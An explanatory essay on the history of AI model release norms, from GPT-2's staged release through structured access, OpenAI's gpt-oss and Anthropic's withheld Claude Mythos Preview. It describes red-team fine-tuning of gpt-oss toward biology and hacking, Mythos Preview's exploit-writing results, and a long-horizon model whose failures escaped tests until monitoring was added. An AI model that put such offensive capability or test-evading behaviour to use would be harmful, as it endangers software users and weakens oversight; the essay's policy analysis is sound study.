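Training has since become so cheap that a similar delay would be hard to achieve today. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train. He could now beat its average score on a set of 22 tests with three hours of training, for about $73, though the model that does so need not have the same size or design. His earlier rerun of GPT-2 took 24 hours and cost $672, according to 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, and this was very probably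 the full-size model.

The lower figure of $20, which Willison gave in June 2024 for a "GPT-2 class" model, is almost certainly the cost of training the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters. Six days earlier, in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, he had described a run that produced that version at the same price.

### Did secrecy harm research and defence?

Zhang's article in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, separates destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Zhang argues that society has to restrict access to bombs because knowing about them protects no one, but that deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew pictures could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done little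 damage because everybody knows about it. Zhang concludes that OpenAI should spread knowledge of GPT-2 as widely as possible, and that publishing the model would do this better than a research blog.

He also feared that others might copy OpenAI's secrecy. AI researchers progress quickly because they can build on each other's models and check each other's claims. Anandkumar added that withholding the model hurt students and academics with little computing power, while rich and malicious groups could train their own. Zhang did accept a short delay for especially risky work, provided that OpenAI committed to a release date.

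Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered him in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He argued that people pass on most of what they know through language and use pictures mainly to back it up, so learning to distrust text would do much more harm than learning to distrust photographs. Websites might have to abolish anonymity, or people might retreat into small circles of those they already trust.

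Zelikman worried most about astroturfing, or faking popular support. Until then, a campaign could either send cheap messages that all looked alike or have people write varied ones. GPT-2 could produce varied messages cheaply, and its trouble with long texts would not show in short comments. He expected someone to reproduce the model within months but hoped that lawmakers would use the time. He also favoured giving the model to some non-profit institutions under contract, much as OpenAI did from May.

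Zelikman had the better argument about the threat. Max Weiss's flood of synthetic comments in October closely matched what Zelikman had described. But Weiss needed only the smallest model, so his experiment gives little support to withholding the largest one. Zhang's comparison with Photoshop explains how people might learn to doubt a single fake, but a thousand invented comments can mislead an official who never looks closely at any of them.

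Howard argued that release would help defenders, who need the same tools as attackers, and that a large community would use those tools better than a few well-funded laboratories. He still ended undecided, because publishing the model would bring misuse sooner and withholding it would leave people less prepared.

The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could study it, went further and argued that the best defence against such a generator was a detector made from the generator itself. Rowan Zellers, who led the work, told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it". His team published its detectors at once but held back the largest generator because some colleagues considered it dangerous. Zellers sent that generator to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google. This gave academics much easier access than OpenAI's negotiated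 agreements did, but it provided almost no security.

OpenAI's detection results partly contradicted the Grover team. OpenAI's best detector was based on RoBERTa, which is not a text generator. Training such a detector mainly requires examples of the generator's output, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each model and setting in May. Researchers could therefore do a good deal of defensive work without the weights.

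Only researchers with the weights could generate new text using other sampling methods or fine-tuned models, and detectors often missed such text. One reason OpenAI gave for releasing the full model in November was that it would help with detection. Zellers and Howard were therefore right that withholding GPT-2 slowed some defensive research, though by less than the Grover team's claim implied.

By August some observers had begun to judge staged release separately from the danger GPT-2 posed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for something so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for later projects. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the attempt to design a gradual release process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had held back the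 largest Grover model with far less publicity.

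## How did the episode change the way AI models are released?

The GPT-2 release got many AI researchers talking about when to publish a model, but few developers copied OpenAI's practice of publishing larger and larger versions until all were public. OpenAI itself dropped the practice in 2020, when it offered its next model, GPT-3, only through a service it controlled. Since then the debate has mostly been over who may use a model and on what conditions.

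### Advice on publication

Solaiman and colleagues ended their 2019 report with three recommendations for AI developers:

- build frameworks for weighing the benefits and harms of a release
- build the legal and technical infrastructure that lets outside researchers study a model's risks early
- open channels of communication between organisations

The request for better communication came from OpenAI's experience with GPT-2. Before February 2019, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar models. After that, it mostly could not find out how far attempts to replicate GPT-2 had progressed. This gap was serious because withholding a model achieves little if someone else is about to publish an equivalent.

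In June 2019 OpenAI began working on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, which had co-hosted the dinner in March. The project led to the Partnership's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper with six recommendations. It recommends that researchers report the likely consequences of their work in their papers and make it normal to discuss them. Heads of research should review consequences earlier in a project and commend people who identify harmful ones. Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate review for risky papers.

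GPT-2's influence on this white paper is well documented, because OpenAI took part in the project and the paper names the staged release as a pilot. Its second pilot was the 2020 requirement that authors submitting to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, describe the broader impact of their work. The requirement resembles the staged release, but the Partnership on AI does not claim that GPT-2 led to it, and researchers had other reasons to think about harm, such as the use of facial recognition for surveillance.

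The white paper gave little guidance to a company with a finished model to release, because it focuses on research papers and leaves common rules for launching products to later work. When it was published, OpenAI had already been offering access to GPT-3 for almost a year.

Researchers were fairly open to review before publication. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,030 researchers with papers at two top machine-learning conferences. They sent it in September and October 2019, just before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, and 524 people (17%) answered at least part of it. Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review" (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). Each person also said how openly researchers should share three items drawn at random from a list of seven. Only 22% thought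 researchers must always share the trained model, compared with 84% for a general description of the methods.

So even among researchers, only a minority believed that a laboratory must always publish its model. But the survey gives OpenAI less support than the 59% suggests. Zhang and colleagues defined review as a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, which people can favour without wanting anything withheld, and respondents generally still wanted to encourage the sharing of models. Zhang and colleagues also report no earlier answers to these questions, so it is unclear whether GPT-2 had changed any minds.

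### From downloads to a service

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API, which lets other people's programs send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get a reply. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) treats this as an early example of the approach named in his title, which means letting people use a model through a service the developer controls, without giving them the weights. He writes that OpenAI had commercial motives but also feared mass-produced disinformation, as it had with GPT-2. How much this fear mattered is hard to say, because a company that wants to charge for a model has good reason to keep the weights anyway.

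Shevlane's argument is based on a model being both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer who can only publish or withhold information has no good middle option, because users either know too little to run the model or enough to use it for anything. In his example, the developers of Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but determined users could find a substitute online. A developer also can't take back information that turns out to be harmful, or stop the people who have it from sharing it.

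Structured access combines two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from retraining or copying the model to get around the use controls. With GPT-3, OpenAI generally allowed customers to extract keywords from a text, banned spam, and decided case by case whether to allow social media posts. It could monitor what customers did, block those who broke the rules, and change the rules later.

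In Shevlane's view, GPT-2's release was not structured access, because OpenAI controlled only the model's size and anyone with the weights could alter the model. He calls size a very imprecise control, since a smaller model is worse at useful tasks as well as harmful ones. A small model can also still be good enough to do harm, as Max Weiss showed by using one to generate comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan. If Weiss had needed OpenAI's service, the company could have cut him off, provided it was monitoring use and noticed one customer requesting a thousand comments on the same consultation.

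After two years of running the service, OpenAI reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. This is a good argument for releasing models in a way that the developer can still change. If OpenAI had learned this about GPT-2 in September 2019, it could have held back the largest model but done nothing about the three smaller ones it had already released.

One objection to structured access is that it gives the developer a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that publishing the weights would not distribute that power, because each user could do as they like but would have no say in what others do. He suggests that governments set standards for access, or that an independent body run a shared platform for many developers' models. This is reasonable in principle, but where no such body exists, the company decides on access.

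### Who decides, and about what?

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, whereas in 2019 people often argued as if OpenAI had to either publish GPT-2 or keep it secret. Solaiman had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and was working at Hugging Face by 2023.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, though they may read about the system | Google's Imagen |
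| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system as time passes | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use it through a simple interface such as a website | ChatGPT |
| API | Build programs on it, sometimes fine-tune it | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter it on their own computers | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The same, with the training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

The scale makes it easier to discuss intermediate options, but "staged" fits awkwardly because the other levels describe what people can do with a system at a given time, while a staged release moves from one level to another. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 would now count as downloadable. A leak can end a staged release early. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

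Solaiman found that developers closed or limited access to language models more often after GPT-2 than before. The timing alone is weak evidence that OpenAI's example caused this change. The restricted models were mostly larger ones from big companies, which had commercial reasons to restrict them. Models with fewer than six billion parameters generally stayed more open, and groups founded on openness, such as EleutherAI, continued to publish everything.

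A proposal from Stanford University draws more clearly on GPT-2. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) cites the GPT-2 report for the idea of releasing models in stages, but proposes conditions for each stage. For example, a developer should give the general public access only after some time has passed for analysis and the model has met a safety standard, something OpenAI had not set in 2019.

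Liang and colleagues also proposed a review board to advise on which researchers get access to unreleased models. A developer would describe the models on offer, and researchers would apply with a short plan that covers the risks. At least three board members, including the developer, would review each application. The board would then recommend approval, rejection or a delay.

The proposal would have fixed part of what was wrong with OpenAI's partnerships, in which the company chose the researchers and negotiated each agreement in private. But the developer would still make the final decision, and the board's only leverage would be that a developer ignoring its advice would have to do so publicly. The proposal also covers only research access, while most people now use AI models through products.

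### OpenAI publishes weights again

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2, publishing both sizes on the same day. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers imitated a malicious user by fine-tuning the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They gave it web browsing for the biology tasks and practice in breaking into test systems for the hacking. Even then it did worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered as a service and had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The fine-tuned model was at most slightly better at the biology tasks than other companies' public models.

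OpenAI had explained its reasoning a few months earlier in *How we think about safety and alignment*, where it wrote that anyone who shares a model's weights should consider how a malicious party could modify it, including by fine-tuning. The Middlebury Institute's researchers had done something similar on a small scale when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writings. OpenAI had relied heavily on publishing a smaller model and watching for misuse with GPT-2, but for gpt-oss it tried to measure the worst case before release, which makes more sense when nobody can undo the release.

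The tests did not cover disinformation, so a model that was very good at propaganda could have passed them. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had stopped treating disinformation as a critical risk that April.

### Was GPT-2 a precedent or a mistake?

*How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, also started an argument about what OpenAI had been doing in 2019. The company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, a developer could only practise for the jump by treating current systems "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had taken this approach with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and preferred what it calls iterative deployment, releasing successive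 systems and learning from how each is used.

The wording seems to have changed soon after publication. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi quotes a version that described the caution as "disproportionate" and stated that OpenAI "didn't release the model". The current page reads "initially didn't release", which is more accurate.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and had since left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and said it foreshadowed that approach. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He added that none of this depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He feared that OpenAI's post was setting up a burden of proof under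 which staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they could hold a model back.

The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the motive. OpenAI's February post was about misuses it thought possible with existing technology. Solaiman and colleagues wanted to use findings from the smaller models to decide about the larger ones, which only works if progress is fairly gradual. OpenAI also wanted practice. It cited its Charter's prediction that it would publish less in future, and Brundage said on release day that OpenAI hoped to establish a norm. But practice is just as useful to a company that expects its models to improve gradually.

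But "100% consistent" goes too far, because OpenAI had not announced any stages in February. Iterative deployment as OpenAI has mostly practised it since GPT-3 also relies on services that the company can change or switch off. The blogger thezvi makes a similar distinction between open and closed iterative deployment and argues that a developer can move much faster with the closed kind. He defends the caution over GPT-2 as a way to test for harm while OpenAI could still turn the model off, though it could do this only with the sizes it had not yet published.

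OpenAI's caution was large compared with the harm GPT-2 turned out to do, but OpenAI could not have known that in February 2019, and thezvi is right that the worries look silly mainly in hindsight. CSET reported at the end of 2019 that reactions in AI policy circles had been largely positive because OpenAI had started to develop norms for riskier research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

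Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, raised a different problem with OpenAI's post. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and OpenAI's next system might differ a lot from its last. In July 2026 OpenAI described a case of this kind in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. It had let some staff use a model trained to work on long tasks, saw failures that its tests had missed, and paused access. It added new tests and closer monitoring before restoring limited access. OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment, but the careful first stage took place inside the company, before any outsider had the model.

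### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees, announced Claude Mythos Preview but released neither its weights nor a public service, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. OpenAI had at least published a small version of GPT-2 when it withheld the larger ones. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own code and in widely used free software. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined a programme called Project Glasswing. By June the preview had gone to about 150 organisations, as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

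Anthropic had far more evidence that Mythos Preview could be misused than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in February 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without detecting the problem. In a test on known weaknesses in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model had written two in several hundred attempts.

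Most of these results came from Anthropic's own tests, but the software's maintainers could check the flaws themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Mythos Preview and found in April that it was the first model to beat the institute's small test network. That network was weakly defended, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. Still, it tested the feared harm directly, whereas the GPT-2 reader studies mostly measured only whether people found a text credible.

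Restricting access had a clearer purpose with Mythos Preview than with GPT-2. There were thousands of faults to repair, and the partners included companies that could repair them, whereas with GPT-2 there had been nothing to repair, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation had objected. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, told Axios that other developers would have comparable models in six to 18 months. Defenders therefore had a limited time to make the repairs.

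On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class made safe for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a weaker model answers instead when a user asks about certain risky subjects, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A small group of defenders got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released this public version less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient.

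In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies, describes the warnings about Mythos as part of a familiar routine of "scare, hype, release." He notes that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark are all named on OpenAI's GPT-2 post and later went to Anthropic. He adds that Anthropic's valuation rose after the warnings and that the world had not ended two months later.

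Marcus is right about the people and the incentive. Graham also told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, which makes the decision sound less dramatic than the headlines did. But the lack of a catastrophe while only selected organisations had the model is little evidence of what would have happened if everyone had had it. OpenAI eventually published the model it had withheld, with no safeguards, whereas Anthropic kept the most dangerous abilities restricted and never published the weights. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, agreed that calling a model too dangerous is a great way to create buzz, but he expected that the caution was justified this time. The evidence supports him, since Anthropic could point to attacks that worked on real software, while OpenAI had fluent news stories and a list of possible misuses.
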